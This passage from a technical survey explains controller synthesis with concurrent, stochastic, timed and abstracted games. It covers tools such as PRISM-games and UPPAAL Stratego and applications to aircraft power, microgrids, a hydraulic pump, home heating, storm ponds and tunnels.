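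The turn-based model was too pessimistic about the investor, but such models can also make a system look safer than it is. In another case, three service providers share information about whether a user pays. An earlier turn-based model made the user finish with one provider before approaching the next. In the concurrent model, the user could send requests to several providers at once and obtain more services without paying before the providers could warn each other. A designer using the turn-based model would have underestimated the losses. The turn-based model of the corridor misses a crash in the same way.

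### Why good strategies may need tiny probabilities

The *patience* of a memoryless randomised strategy is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen note that a patience equal to the number of available moves is enough for almost-sure reachability. For limit-sure reachability, the patience may have to grow doubly exponentially with the number of states.

Such numbers arise, for example, in a game with n steps. At each step the opponent secretly picks "low" or "high", and the player guesses at the same moment. A correct guess takes the player up one step, and the player wins by passing the top one. A wrong guess of "low" sends the player back to the bottom, while a wrong guess of "high" loses the game.

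The player must guess "high" with positive probability at every step, or the opponent could pick "high" there and block the player's progress forever, but each such guess risks a loss. Suppose the player wants to keep the probability of losing to at most about e.

1. At the top step, the opponent can pick "low", so the player may guess "high" with probability at most e.
2. One step below, the opponent can pick "low" there and "high" at the top. From this step, the player now wins only with probability about e per attempt, and returns to the bottom after most failures. The risk must be small compared with that chance of winning, so the probability of guessing "high" here can be only about e × e = e².
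3. At the third step from the top, the chance of winning from the two steps above is e × e² = e³, so the limit is e × e³ = e⁴.

The exponent doubles with each further step. With ten steps and e = 1/10, the player must guess "high" at the bottom with a probability of about 10⁻⁵¹². Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so a player following the rounded strategy would never leave the bottom step.

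These probabilities also made it hard to determine how difficult concurrent games are to solve. The obvious method is to guess a good strategy and check it, but writing out such probabilities in full can take exponential space. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, improved the bounds for both reachability and long-run averages. For long-run averages, the bounds changed as follows:

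| Problem | Earlier bounds | New bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate the value | In TFNP[NP] | In TFNP |
| Decide whether the value is at least a given threshold | In PSPACE; at least as hard as SQRT-SUM | In both ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ; at least as hard as PosSLP |

TFNP contains problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Under the earlier bound, the check also needed an *oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. The new upper bound for approximation matches the one for turn-based games with random outcomes, which also have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

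Comparing the value with a threshold exactly is harder, because the two may be extremely close. ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and co-∃ℝ contains their complements. Problems in both classes can be solved with polynomial memory. SQRT-SUM is the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number, which may have exponentially many digits. The new lower bound holds even for deterministic games with two moves per player.

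For the approximation result, Asadi and Chatterjee write each probability as a short sum of positive and negative powers of two, with the exponents in binary. The number 2⁻¹ − 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ then takes two terms instead of more than a thousand binary digits. Their certificate contains a strategy for each player and upper and lower bounds on what each strategy achieves. A program can check the bounds by updating each state once, much as in one round of the value computation above. The hard part of the proof was showing that a short certificate always exists. The result does not provide a fast way to find one.

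### Templates for simultaneous moves

A strategy template for a turn-based game restricts how often the controller takes certain moves. In a concurrent game it has to restrict probabilities instead. In *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, published in January 2026, Anand and colleagues use three kinds of rule:

- An unsafe action must have probability 0.
- A live group lists actions that need a positive probability, and the states where this applies. If the group covers several states, it may be enough to satisfy it in one of them.
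- The probabilities of a co-live action must have a finite sum over the whole play, so that the controller eventually stops taking it. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy this rule, but a constant 1/100 does not.

In one example, a controlled robot and another robot move around a small grid at the same time, each clockwise or anticlockwise. The controlled robot has to keep returning to a green region while the other is elsewhere. From some positions, the other robot can block either direction if it can predict the controlled robot's choice. The template therefore requires both directions to have positive probability, but does not fix the values.

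This freedom lets the controlled robot adapt while the system is running. If the other robot favours one direction, the controlled robot can estimate how often and shift its own probabilities to reach the green region sooner. Even if the estimate is wrong, the controlled robot wins with probability 1 as long as it stays within the template.

The templates cover safety, Büchi objectives and *co-Büchi* objectives, which require the play to stay in a given set from some point on. For specifications with several such objectives, Anand and colleagues merge the templates, as they do for turn-based games. They found that templates rarely conflicted in tests adapted from the competition for synthesis tools. Other software offers little support for these objectives. PRISM-games, for instance, handles concurrent games but not Büchi or co-Büchi conditions.

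### Choosing a model

The turn-based model fits when a system and its environment alternate moves, and the concurrent model fits when they move at the same time (Jurdziński, Kupferman and Henzinger, *Trading Probability for Fairness*, 2002). A protocol in which each side waits for the other's message is turn-based. Anand and colleagues give examples of concurrent systems, such as a person and a robot emptying a dishwasher together, or a drone landing in changing wind. They note that most work on controlling physical systems nevertheless uses turn-based games.

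The designer needs to know whether each player sees the other's latest move before committing to its own. A high sampling rate helps only if the controller can still act on what it detects. If A checks the corridor every 0.1 seconds and can stop before the entrance, it can react when B sets off, so the model can treat setting off and entering as separate moves. If A cannot stop in time, the two entries are effectively simultaneous, however good the sensor is.

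Even the concurrent model can give players too much information when communication is delayed, because it assumes that both see the current state at the start of every round. If A chooses every 0.1 seconds but information about B arrives 0.3 seconds late, A makes about three choices before learning of a change in B. The designer can make each round longer than the delay, or use a model in which players see only part of the state.

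If B can see A commit to a move but A cannot see B commit, the designer can use a turn-based game in which A commits first, B replies, and both moves then take effect together. This is also a cautious choice when nobody knows who sees what. For sure winning, it gives the same answer as the concurrent game, since in both games A needs a single move that works against every reply. Ordinary turn-based solvers can therefore compute sure guarantees for concurrent systems. In WW, entering does not work against every reply, because B can reply by entering before A is inside.

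A randomised controller's choices must also be unpredictable to the other player and independent of that player's choices. Two vehicles of the same model with the same random seed would make the same choice in every round and eventually enter the corridor together.

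## Games with chance, clocks and continuous motion

The corridor game does not model brakes that occasionally fail, the number of seconds a vehicle needs to clear the corridor, or the vehicle's exact position along it. Extensions of the basic game add random events, measured time and continuous motion.

### Chance

In a *turn-based stochastic game*, one player still controls each state, but that player's action only sets the probabilities of the possible next states. Given a game and a target, a solver computes the highest probability with which the controller can guarantee reaching the target, and a strategy that achieves it.

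In the following game, a robot has to deliver a parcel. It chooses a route at its depot, D. The long route leads to a junction, J, where a passer-by, who represents the environment, may get in the way. At R the robot is low on charge and has to go back to the depot.

| State | Who moves | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | controller | short route: success 0.8, failure 0.2 | long route: to J |
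| J | environment | stand aside: success 0.9, failure 0.1 | obstruct: success 0.5, to R 0.5 |
| R | controller | return: to D 0.8, failure 0.2 | none |

*Value iteration* works in rounds, as it does for concurrent games, starting from 1 for success and 0 for everything else. It is simpler here because only one player chooses in each state, so the solver has no matrix games to solve. If δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the new value of a controller state is

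vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For an environment state, the solver takes the minimum instead.

| Round | D | J | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.662 |
| Limit | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.667 |

In round 3, the robot gets 0.9 if the passer-by stands aside at J and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82 if the passer-by obstructs it, so the value is 0.82. The short route looks best for the first three rounds, but the long route is better, even though the passer-by always obstructs. A solver that stopped too early would choose the wrong route.

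*Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) lists *interval iteration* among the ways to improve accuracy. This method also computes an upper bound, which starts at 1 in every state except failure. At D, the upper bound falls to 0.844 after eight rounds, so the true value lies between 0.828 and 0.844. The solver can continue until the gap is small enough.

Designers state requirements for these games in *rPATL*, which adds probabilities and rewards to the coalition formulas of ATL. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, define its two main operators:

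- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ] means that coalition C can make ψ hold with probability at least q, whatever the other players do.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R≤x [F φ] means that C can keep the expected total cost of reaching φ to at most x.

With q = 0.8 and "eventually success" as ψ, the robot satisfies the first formula at D and J but not at R. The cost operator can mislead designers because, by default, it assigns infinite cost to a run that never reaches the target. This robot fails at least one time in six if the passer-by obstructs it, so its expected energy use "until delivery" is infinite, however little it uses per trip.

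The tool PRISM-games takes a model made of interacting modules and an rPATL formula, and computes the probabilities and a strategy. It constructs the whole game before solving it, so memory often limits the size of the games it can handle. Kwiatkowska and colleagues reduced this problem with decision diagrams, like those in GR(1) tools. Constructing a model of a robot navigating around people, with 8.7 million states, took 2.7 seconds, compared with nearly three hours when the tool stored each state separately. They built and solved a version with 17 million states in under three minutes, while the older method ran out of its 16 GB of memory. But the numerical part was often slower with diagrams. A scheduling problem with 9.6 million states took 6,636 seconds, compared with 1,934 using the older method.

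### "Never" and "with probability at most p"

*Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) distinguishes a guarantee that every run meets the specification from a guarantee that a run meets it with probability at least 1 − ε. The difference matters a great deal in the corridor if, on each turn that B tries to stay out while A is inside, B's brakes fail with probability 1 in 10,000 and it rolls in.

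If A must never crash, it can never enter, because even an unlikely crash is a possible play. Requiring safety only "with probability 1" still doesn't let A enter, since Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *SOS* that this is the same as requiring safety on every run. A crash happens after finitely many steps, so if it is possible, its probability is above zero.

If the designer accepts a crash probability of at most 1%, A can go through 100 times, with a total risk of 0.995%. After 10,000 passes the risk is 63%, and if A keeps going for ever, a crash is certain. The designer therefore needs to limit the time or the number of passes as well as the probability.

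To guarantee "never", the model only has to include every event that can happen, but to guarantee "at most p", its probabilities also have to be right. If B's brakes really fail once in 1,000 turns, A's 100 passes carry a risk of 9.5%.

### Clocks

A *timed game* adds clocks that all run at the same speed. Moves can depend on the clocks' values and can reset them to zero. At each moment the controller either acts or waits, and the environment may act while the controller waits.

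Cassez, David and colleagues, in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*, use an example with a single clock, x. With descriptive names for its locations, the moves are:

| From | To | Who moves | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | ready | controller | x ≤ 1 |
| start | detour | environment | x < 1; resets x to 0 |
| start | dead end | environment | x > 1 |
| ready | goal | controller | x ≥ 2 |
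| ready | detour | environment | x < 1 |
| detour | holding | controller | at any time |
| holding | ready | controller | x ≤ 1 |

The clock can take infinitely many values, so a solver can't list all the states. It groups them into *zones*, which are sets of clock values defined by comparing clocks, or differences between two clocks, with whole numbers. For example, "x ≤ 1" is a zone, and so is "x ≤ 5 and x − y ≥ 2". Finitely many zones are enough because the rules contain only finitely many numbers, and all clock values above the largest of them allow the same moves.

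The solver can then work backwards from the goal, as it does for an attractor:

1. At "ready", the controller wins if x ≥ 1. The environment can no longer interfere, so the controller waits until x = 2 and moves to the goal.
2. At "holding", it wins if x ≤ 1, by waiting until x is exactly 1 and then moving to "ready".
3. At "detour", it wins if x ≤ 1, by moving to "holding" at once.
4. At "ready", it now wins for every value of x, because the environment can only send it to a winning part of "detour".
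5. At "start", it wins if x ≤ 1, by moving to "ready" at once.

The wait in step 2 is essential. If the controller returned to "ready" any earlier, the environment could keep sending it back to "detour" forever.

Cassez and colleagues' algorithm explores forwards from the starting state and passes information about winning states backwards as it finds them, so it can stop before exploring everything. They tested it on a production cell, where a two-armed robot moves metal plates from a belt to a press and then to another belt. With five, six and seven plates, the fully optimised version took 2, 12 and 124 seconds to find a winning strategy. When no winning strategy existed, it took 7, 135 and 4,075 seconds to show this.

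The algorithm became the tool UPPAAL Tiga. Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues report in *UPPAAL-Tiga* (2007) that by then it was more than 1,000 times faster than the prototype on large examples. The tool outputs a strategy that lists, for each zone, which action the controller should take or whether it should wait. However, that version could return a strategy that wins by performing infinitely many actions in a finite time, so that the clock never reaches the dangerous moment. No physical controller can do this, and Behrmann and colleagues left the problem to a later version.

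### Safe first, then cheap

A strategy from Tiga is safe but may waste energy or time. *Uppaal Stratego*, by David, Jensen and colleagues, describes a tool of the same name that deals with safety and cost separately. Its input is a timed game with probabilities and prices.

1. It ignores the probabilities and prices, and uses Tiga to compute the most permissive safe strategy for the resulting timed game.
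2. It puts the probabilities and prices back, runs many simulations in which the controller takes only permitted actions, and learns which of these actions are cheapest on average.

The final strategy is safe because it chooses only among safe actions. The method works for safety requirements and for goals with a deadline. Goals without a deadline, like the arbiter's, generally have no most permissive strategy.

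*CommonUppRoad* (2024) illustrates the idea with an agent that prefers to move slowly but must arrive on time. Suppose a robot has seven seconds to cover 10 metres. Moving fast always covers 2 metres per second, while moving slowly saves energy but covers either 1 or 2 metres per second, at random. The permissive strategy allows a slow second only if the robot could cover just 1 metre in it and still arrive on time by moving fast afterwards. The robot can therefore always move slowly for four seconds and then fast for three, and it can move slowly for longer if any of those four seconds covers 2 metres. The robot then learns when to move slowly within these limits.

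The learning step uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run cost of each action from sample runs. *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) explains that Stratego divides continuous states into regions and refines the division as it learns. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the strategy may cost more than expected, but it remains safe as long as the timed game includes everything that can happen. David and colleagues note that the tool can check further properties of a learned strategy only by simulation, which gives estimates, because the exact method needs a strategy described entirely by zones.

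Ashok and colleagues applied the two steps to a car that must keep a safe distance from the car in front while following it as closely as possible. They also bounded the cars' movement between decisions so that the safety guarantee holds continuously. Stratego's strategy was a list of almost six million configurations, too long for a small embedded computer. They converted it into a decision tree with 2,713 nodes that was just as safe and kept the car just as close to the one in front. Allowing a somewhat larger gap between the cars reduced the tree to 1,247 nodes.

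### Continuous motion

The position and speed of a car vary continuously, so a game that lists its states would need infinitely many of them. *Abstraction* replaces the *plant*, the physical system that the controller acts on, with a finite game:

1. Divide the plant's state space into cells. Choose a finite set of inputs, such as accelerations, and a fixed period for which the controller holds each input.
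2. For each cell and input, calculate a region that contains every state the plant could reach after one period, from anywhere in the cell and under any disturbance within a stated limit. List all the cells that this region touches.
3. Solve the game in which the controller chooses an input and the environment chooses one of the listed cells.
4. While the plant is running, measure its state, find the cell that contains it and apply the input that the strategy gives for that cell.

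Steps 1 to 3 produce a table of inputs, and step 4 turns the table into a controller for the plant. Let Q(x) be the cell that contains state x, F(x, u) the set of states that the plant can reach from x under input u, and F̂(c, u) the list of cells from step 2. The guarantee carries over to the plant if

Q(F(x, u)) ⊆ F̂(Q(x), u)

for every state x and every input u that the game allows in its cell, and if the plant can carry out each of those inputs. This condition makes Q a *feedback refinement relation*. It means that wherever the plant goes next, the game has already allowed for that cell. By repeating the argument at every step, designers can match each run of the plant to a play of the game, and the controller wins every such play. Cells that count as safe must also lie entirely within the safe region, and goal cells entirely within the goal.

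The lists in step 2 usually include moves that the plant can't make. Suppose one input moves a cart forward by 0.4 to 0.6 metres, and the cells are 1 metre wide. A cart between 3 and 4 metres along the track can end up between 3.4 and 4.6 metres, so it may stay in the same cell or reach the next one. The real cart leaves its cell within three steps, but in the game the environment can keep it there forever, so the game doesn't guarantee that the cart will advance. With cells 0.25 metres wide, a cart between 3 and 3.25 metres ends up between 3.4 and 3.85 metres and always leaves its cell.

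If a controller wins the game on the abstraction, it also works on the plant, but if none wins, a controller for the plant may still exist. Recent methods estimate how much the abstraction misses. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) solves a second, optimistic game on the same grid of 20 by 14 cells. The set of states from which the plant can stay safe lies between the winning sets of the two games, so a small gap between them shows that the usable controller misses few safe states. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) also identifies states from which no controller can reach the target safely, if the set of inputs is finite.

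### The number of cells

Smaller cells make the game more accurate, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 cells per dimension, three dimensions need a million cells, and six dimensions, enough for a position and a velocity in space, need a trillion. At one byte per cell, a trillion cells take up a terabyte, not counting the moves. Making each cell a quarter as wide, as in the cart example, multiplies the number of cells in six dimensions by 4,096.

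*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) proves that the number of cells needed for a given average accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, however the designer divides the space. The proof covers systems without inputs or random disturbances, and it averages accuracy over the whole state space. A controller may need high accuracy only in a few places, such as near obstacles.

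*Multi-layered abstraction* takes advantage of this by using large cells where possible and small ones where necessary. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) calculates moves between small cells only when the solver needs them. For example, a square with 100 small cells along each side has 10,000 small cells. If the designer starts with 100 large cells and divides only 10 of them, the total is 90 + 10 × 100 = 1,090. Mallik (2022), in *Pushing the Barriers in Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports that this approach was up to ten times faster on standard examples. But in six dimensions, with 100 small cells along each side, dividing a tenth of the large cells still leaves about 10¹¹ small cells.

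Mallik also abstracted continuous systems with random disturbances into turn-based stochastic games on cells. A strategy that wins such a game with probability 1 gives a controller that meets the specification with probability 1 on the original system.

Designers can also reduce the number of dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so even ten cells per dimension would give 10¹⁴ cells. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) models only the position and velocity of the arm's tip, which takes at most six dimensions. A separate software layer converts the chosen acceleration of the tip into forces at the joints, and the game treats any error in this conversion as a disturbance with a known limit.

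In simulation, Narendra and colleagues' controller reached the goal in every trial without leaving the safe region. Four other planning and control methods succeeded in 76% to 95% of trials and left the safe region in 3.5% to 10%. Looking up an input took 0.05 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.6 for the fastest alternative, but the arm moved less smoothly than with three of the four other methods. The guarantee doesn't cover collisions involving the rest of the arm, such as the elbow. It also depends on the conversion error staying within the assumed limit, which they set from recorded movements.

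Some methods, which Yin and colleagues survey alongside abstraction, avoid a grid altogether. One common approach uses a *barrier function*, a formula that is non-negative only in states from which the controller can stay safe. For a car at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v with maximum braking b, a suitable formula is d − v²/(2b). At 10 metres from the wall and 6 metres per second, with maximum braking of 2 metres per second squared, this gives 10 − 9 = 1, so the car can still stop in time. The formula covers every distance and speed without dividing them into cells. However, someone has to find a suitable formula for each system, which is hard when the motion is complicated. A barrier function by itself also only keeps the system safe, so a requirement such as "keep visiting both rooms" needs additional methods.

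## Uses in power, water, heating and traffic systems

Researchers have used synthesis to design controllers for aircraft power, a hydraulic pump, home heating, storm-water ponds and road tunnels. Most of these cases model a game between a single controller and its environment, and most did not go beyond simulation. The clearest example of real-world use is in Denmark, where a company controls heat pumps in homes with software built on UPPAAL Stratego.

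### Electric power on an aircraft

An aircraft's generators feed *buses*, conductors that supply power to equipment. Heavy switches called *contactors* connect generators to buses and buses to one another. When a generator fails, a controller must open and close contactors so that essential equipment, such as the flight actuators, gets power from another source. Nuzzo, Xu and colleagues write in *A Contract-Based Methodology for Aircraft Electric Power System Design* that engineers usually make small changes to proven designs, partly because they cannot easily estimate how early decisions will affect the finished system.

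Xu, Topcu and Murray, in *Specification and Synthesis of Reactive Protocols for Aircraft Electric Power Distribution*, turned the problem into a GR(1) game. The controller operates the contactors, and the environment decides when generators and rectifiers fail. (A rectifier converts alternating current, AC, to direct current, DC.) Their example has four generators, two rectifiers, six buses and ten contactors, with these requirements:

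- The controller must disconnect any generator or rectifier that fails.
- No closed path may link two AC generators, because a mismatch between them can damage the system.
- Each of the two essential AC buses may be without power for at most three time steps.
- The two DC buses must always have power.

LTL has no clock, so the third requirement needs a counter θ for each essential bus. It goes up by one at every step without power and resets to zero when power returns. The requirement then becomes G(θ ≤ 3), an ordinary safety condition. Contactors take time to move, so the controller chooses only the intended position, and the environment chooses when the contactor follows, within two steps.

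The specification assumes that at least one generator and one rectifier are working at all times, because otherwise no controller could succeed. It also assumes that a failed generator never recovers. Without this assumption, a generator could fail and recover too quickly for its contactor to keep up, and the specification would be unrealisable.

The synthesis tool, TuLiP, took 258 seconds to produce a 2,049-state controller for a version in which only one contactor had a delay. In a simulated run, the generator behind that contactor fails at step 2, but the contactor stays closed until step 4. Until it opens, the controller cannot connect another generator to the bus without breaking the second requirement. The bus therefore has no power for three steps, the longest time allowed, and regains it at step 5.

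Xu and colleagues also tried giving the left and right halves of the system separate controllers, which would shorten the wiring and limit the effect of a fault. Their first specification was unrealisable because, as a counterstrategy showed, the left half could lose both its generators while the right half was not required to send it power. They added this requirement to the right half's guarantees and the left half's assumptions, and both controllers could then be synthesised.

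Splitting the system saved less time than it seems, because the split controllers solved a simpler version of the problem, in which the essential buses may never lose power and so need no counters. Each split controller took 5 seconds to synthesise and had about 120 states, while a single controller for the same version took 10 seconds. Adding one more generator, with a rectifier, two buses and two contactors, raised the single controller's time to 1,000 seconds. The Honeywell design on which Xu and colleagues based their example has six generators and 14 buses.

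The results come from simulation and were not compared with those of an existing controller. The model assumes that sensors are perfect and that contactors and buses never fail. Xu, Topcu and Murray also described a testbed for such controllers with other researchers in 2013.

Some requirements for these systems involve probabilities, which GR(1) cannot express. For example, slides by Nuzzo include a limit of 10⁻⁹ on the probability that an essential load loses power during a mission. Checking this limit would require a model with failure rates.

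### Households that share a power supply

A *microgrid* supplies a neighbourhood from local sources such as wind and sunlight. It works better when households use power at different times, but each household decides when to run its appliances. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues studied a published set of rules for spreading out the demand.

At each time step, a manager contacts a random household, which may have a job to run. A job lasts between one and four steps, and its cost per step equals the number of jobs running at the time. Three jobs therefore cost 3 each, or 9 in total, while four cost 4 each, or 16. The household that starts the fourth job adds 7 to the total but pays only 4, and the others pay the rest. Under rules meant to discourage this, a household should run its job at once if the cost is below an agreed limit, and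 otherwise only with an agreed probability.

Earlier simulations had shown that these rules cut peak demand and total cost if every household followed them. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when some do not. They modelled three days, each divided into 16 steps, as a turn-based stochastic game with two to seven households as players. They then used PRISM-games to compute the best average result that a group of households could guarantee its members if they were free to ignore the limit. Each household's result was the number of its jobs running divided by the cost of running them, added up over the three days.

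Households that ignored the limit alone or in small groups did better than the members of any larger group. Each household therefore had a reason to cheat. The simulations could not reveal this incentive because every simulated household obeyed the limit.

Chen and colleagues proposed a repair that lets the manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeds the limit. When they solved the game again, households did best by all working together, and small groups no longer gained by cheating. Like many of the equilibria in the corridor, the repair works by punishment, but the only penalty for a household is a cancelled job. The researchers devised the repair themselves and used the tool to check it, not to synthesise the manager.

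The game had 743,904 states with five households and 6,241,312 with seven. The largest version took about three and a half minutes to build and 18 minutes to solve. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of households, and the researchers could not go beyond seven. A real neighbourhood would have many more households, so although the analysis found a flaw in the rules, it doesn't prove that the repair works at full scale.

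*Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid using Multi-Player Games*, a 2016 study of houses that share solar power, also gives each house its own goal. It first treats all the houses as one coalition, to find the least energy they could need together, and then lets each house play for itself. The houses would naturally choose simultaneously, but PRISM could handle only turn-based games at the time, so the houses in the model move in a random order at each step. This gives the later houses information they would not really have, which can change the result, as it did for the two investors in the futures market.

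### A hydraulic pump

The company Hydac Electronics provided a problem in which a pump supplies a machine with pressurised oil. The oil sits in an *accumulator*, a tank in which compressed gas pushes on the oil. The tank must always hold between 4.9 and 25.1 litres of oil. Within these limits, less oil is better because a fuller tank has a higher pressure, which takes more energy to maintain and wears out the machine.

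The machine repeats a 20-second cycle in which it uses about 14 litres. At its peak it draws 2.5 litres per second, while the pump delivers only 2.2, so the tank needs a reserve before each peak. The flow to the machine can vary by 0.1 litres per second in either direction. The pump must stay on or off for at least two seconds after each switch.

In *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*, Cassez, Jessen and colleagues modelled a single cycle as a timed game between the pump's controller and the varying demand, and solved it with UPPAAL Tiga. The controller must be able to repeat the cycle for ever, so they searched for a range of oil levels from which it can always complete a cycle safely and finish inside the same range, with a margin to spare.

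In one solution, the cycle starts with between 5.1 and 8.9 litres of oil and ends with between 5.5 and 8.5. Because the ending range lies inside the starting range, the controller can repeat the strategy every cycle. The margin of 0.4 litres at each end allows for errors that the simple model leaves out. The controller measures the oil once per cycle and uses the result to pick one of 14 schedules, each of which turns the pump on at most twice.

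The researchers then checked this controller on a more detailed, continuous model with PHAVer, a tool that computes every state such a system can reach. They allowed errors of 0.01 seconds in switching the pump and 0.06 litres in measuring the oil. The tank always held between 4.97 and 11.84 litres, and at the end of each cycle it held between 5.35 and 8.69 litres, which is within the starting range.

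In simulations of ten cycles, they compared eight synthesised controllers with two existing ones:

| Controller | Average oil level (litres) |
|---|---|
| Simple controller that switches at a low and a high level | 13.45 |
| Controller designed by Hydac's engineers | 11.16 |
| Synthesised controller checked in detail | 7.64 |
| Best synthesised controller | 7.44 |

The best synthesised controller kept 33% less oil in the tank than Hydac's own, and the one described above kept 32% less. These figures measure the oil level, which affects energy use, but not energy use itself. Cassez and colleagues did not report a test on a real pump.

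The comparison of safety is less direct because Hydac's controller, a 400-line program, was too complicated to translate exactly into PHAVer. A simplified version could break the safety limits after four cycles for some variations in demand. The full program may or may not have had this fault. Simulations of it showed no violation, but they covered only ten cycles with randomly varying demand, while PHAVer's analysis covers every variation within the stated limits.

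Bacci, Bouyer and colleagues (2018) studied the pump again using *energy timed automata*, which combine clocks with a quantity, such as oil, that rises and falls. For a class of these models with uncertain flow rates, they proved that an algorithm can decide whether the quantity can stay within its limits for ever. They also showed how to find the smallest upper limit that makes this possible.

### Heating, storm water and traffic lights

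When researchers applied UPPAAL Stratego to floor heating, they used only its learning step and did not first compute a safe strategy, because a room that is slightly too cold is uncomfortable but not dangerous.

*Optimal Controller Synthesis with Application to Floor Heating* (Lux and Srba, 2018) describes a family house with 11 rooms, each with its own hot-water loop and valve. Every 15 minutes, the existing controller opens the valves of the rooms that are too cold and closes the others. It ignores the weather forecast, heat passing between rooms and the heating system's limited capacity. In the game, the new controller sets the valves, while the environment determines the weather and which doors are open.

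The 11 valves have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible settings. Trying every setting for one 15-minute period took nearly three minutes. Trying every combination for two periods would take 2,048 times as long, or about four days. The researchers therefore used Stratego to learn a strategy for only the next 45 minutes, and repeated this every 15 minutes with new temperature readings. They also divided the valves into two groups and optimised one group at a time. This isn't guaranteed to find the best strategy, but in tests it kept the house about as comfortable as the exhaustive search did, with about a tenth of the computation.

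Lux and Srba compared the new controller with the existing one in three-day simulations, using weather from five cities. The new controller reduced a penalty for departing from the target temperatures by 36% to 52%, and energy use by 2% to 12%. The energy saving was smallest for Anadyr in the Russian Far East, presumably because the heating there had to run almost all the time under either controller. They also built a demonstrator with the same control hardware as the house, connected to a simulated house that ran 60 times faster than real time.

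Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues, in *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, extended the approach to six Danish apartments that share a heat pump and a hot-water tank. The existing controller sets the water temperature according to the weather outside. The new one also uses weather forecasts and the next day's electricity prices. Every 15 minutes it chooses the heat pump's power and how much hot water to mix with the cooler water returning from the apartments. Stratego learns a new strategy every 90 minutes, looking 12 hours ahead.

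The researchers fitted a model of the building to a year of sensor data and simulated one week in January 2023. The cost of electricity fell by 43%, from 217.5 to 124 kroner, while comfort stayed about the same. Electricity use fell by 31%, and the rest of the saving came from running the heat pump when electricity was cheap. Larger errors in the weather forecast, of up to 4 °C, reduced the saving by at most one percentage point.

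But the apartments also received 30% less heat under the new controller, which is surprising if comfort hardly changed. The comfort measure penalises rooms that are too warm or too cold, so the old controller may have overheated some rooms. The building may also have ended the week with less heat stored in its walls and floors, which the heating would have to replace later. A longer trial in the real building would help to distinguish these explanations.

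Hasrat and colleagues report that CEDAR, a company launched by one of them, has installed an enhanced version of their system in several real homes. According to the Danish Technological Institute, CEDAR's system builds a model of each house from sensor data and uses Stratego to plan the heat pump's operation. Aalborg University says the company was founded in 2024 and that its main customers are homeowners. The university published a further article on CEDAR's work, *Hot idea* (Witten, 2025), in November 2025.

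The equipment costs about 3,200 kroner (430 euros), including sensors, and CEDAR expects a moderately modern household to save 2,000 to 5,000 kroner a year. Measured savings from the homes would be stronger evidence than the company's projection. The installations show that Stratego can run a heating system outside the laboratory. They provide little evidence about safety-critical use, because the heating controller learns to reduce costs and discomfort and has no worst-case requirement to meet.

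A storm-water detention pond collects rainwater and releases it gradually into a stream. In *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021), the controller adjusts the outlet and the environment supplies the rain. The safety requirement is that the pond must not overflow before a fixed time H. The model records the total overflow so far, *o*, which never decreases. If *o* is still 0 at time H, the pond cannot have overflowed earlier, so the paper states the requirement as the goal of reaching time H with *o* = 0.

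The study tested the method on a model of an existing Danish pond whose outlet has a fixed setting. In one of ten simulated runs with this setting, the water reached the maximum level of 300 centimetres after about 45 hours and the pond overflowed. The synthesised controllers were safe and close to optimal in simulation. However, few ponds have records of their water levels, which makes such models hard to check. The study also models the pond in isolation, although several ponds may drain into the same stream.

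Researchers have also applied Stratego to traffic lights, in *Uppaal Stratego for Intelligent Traffic Lights* (2017). *Modeling R³ Needle Steering in Uppaal* (2022) cites that work, along with uses of the tool in railways and wireless sensor networks.

### Locks, bridges and tunnels in the Netherlands

Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency responsible for national roads and waterways, has worked with Eindhoven University of Technology on controllers for locks, bridges and tunnels. A road tunnel's controller has to coordinate ventilation, lighting, barriers and emergency sensors. For example, it must close the tunnel to traffic when several sensors detect an emergency. According to *Development of a 3D Digital Twin of the Swalmen Tunnel* (2021), engineers are interested in synthesis because such controllers become harder to design by hand and test thoroughly as the number of sensors and moving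 parts grows.

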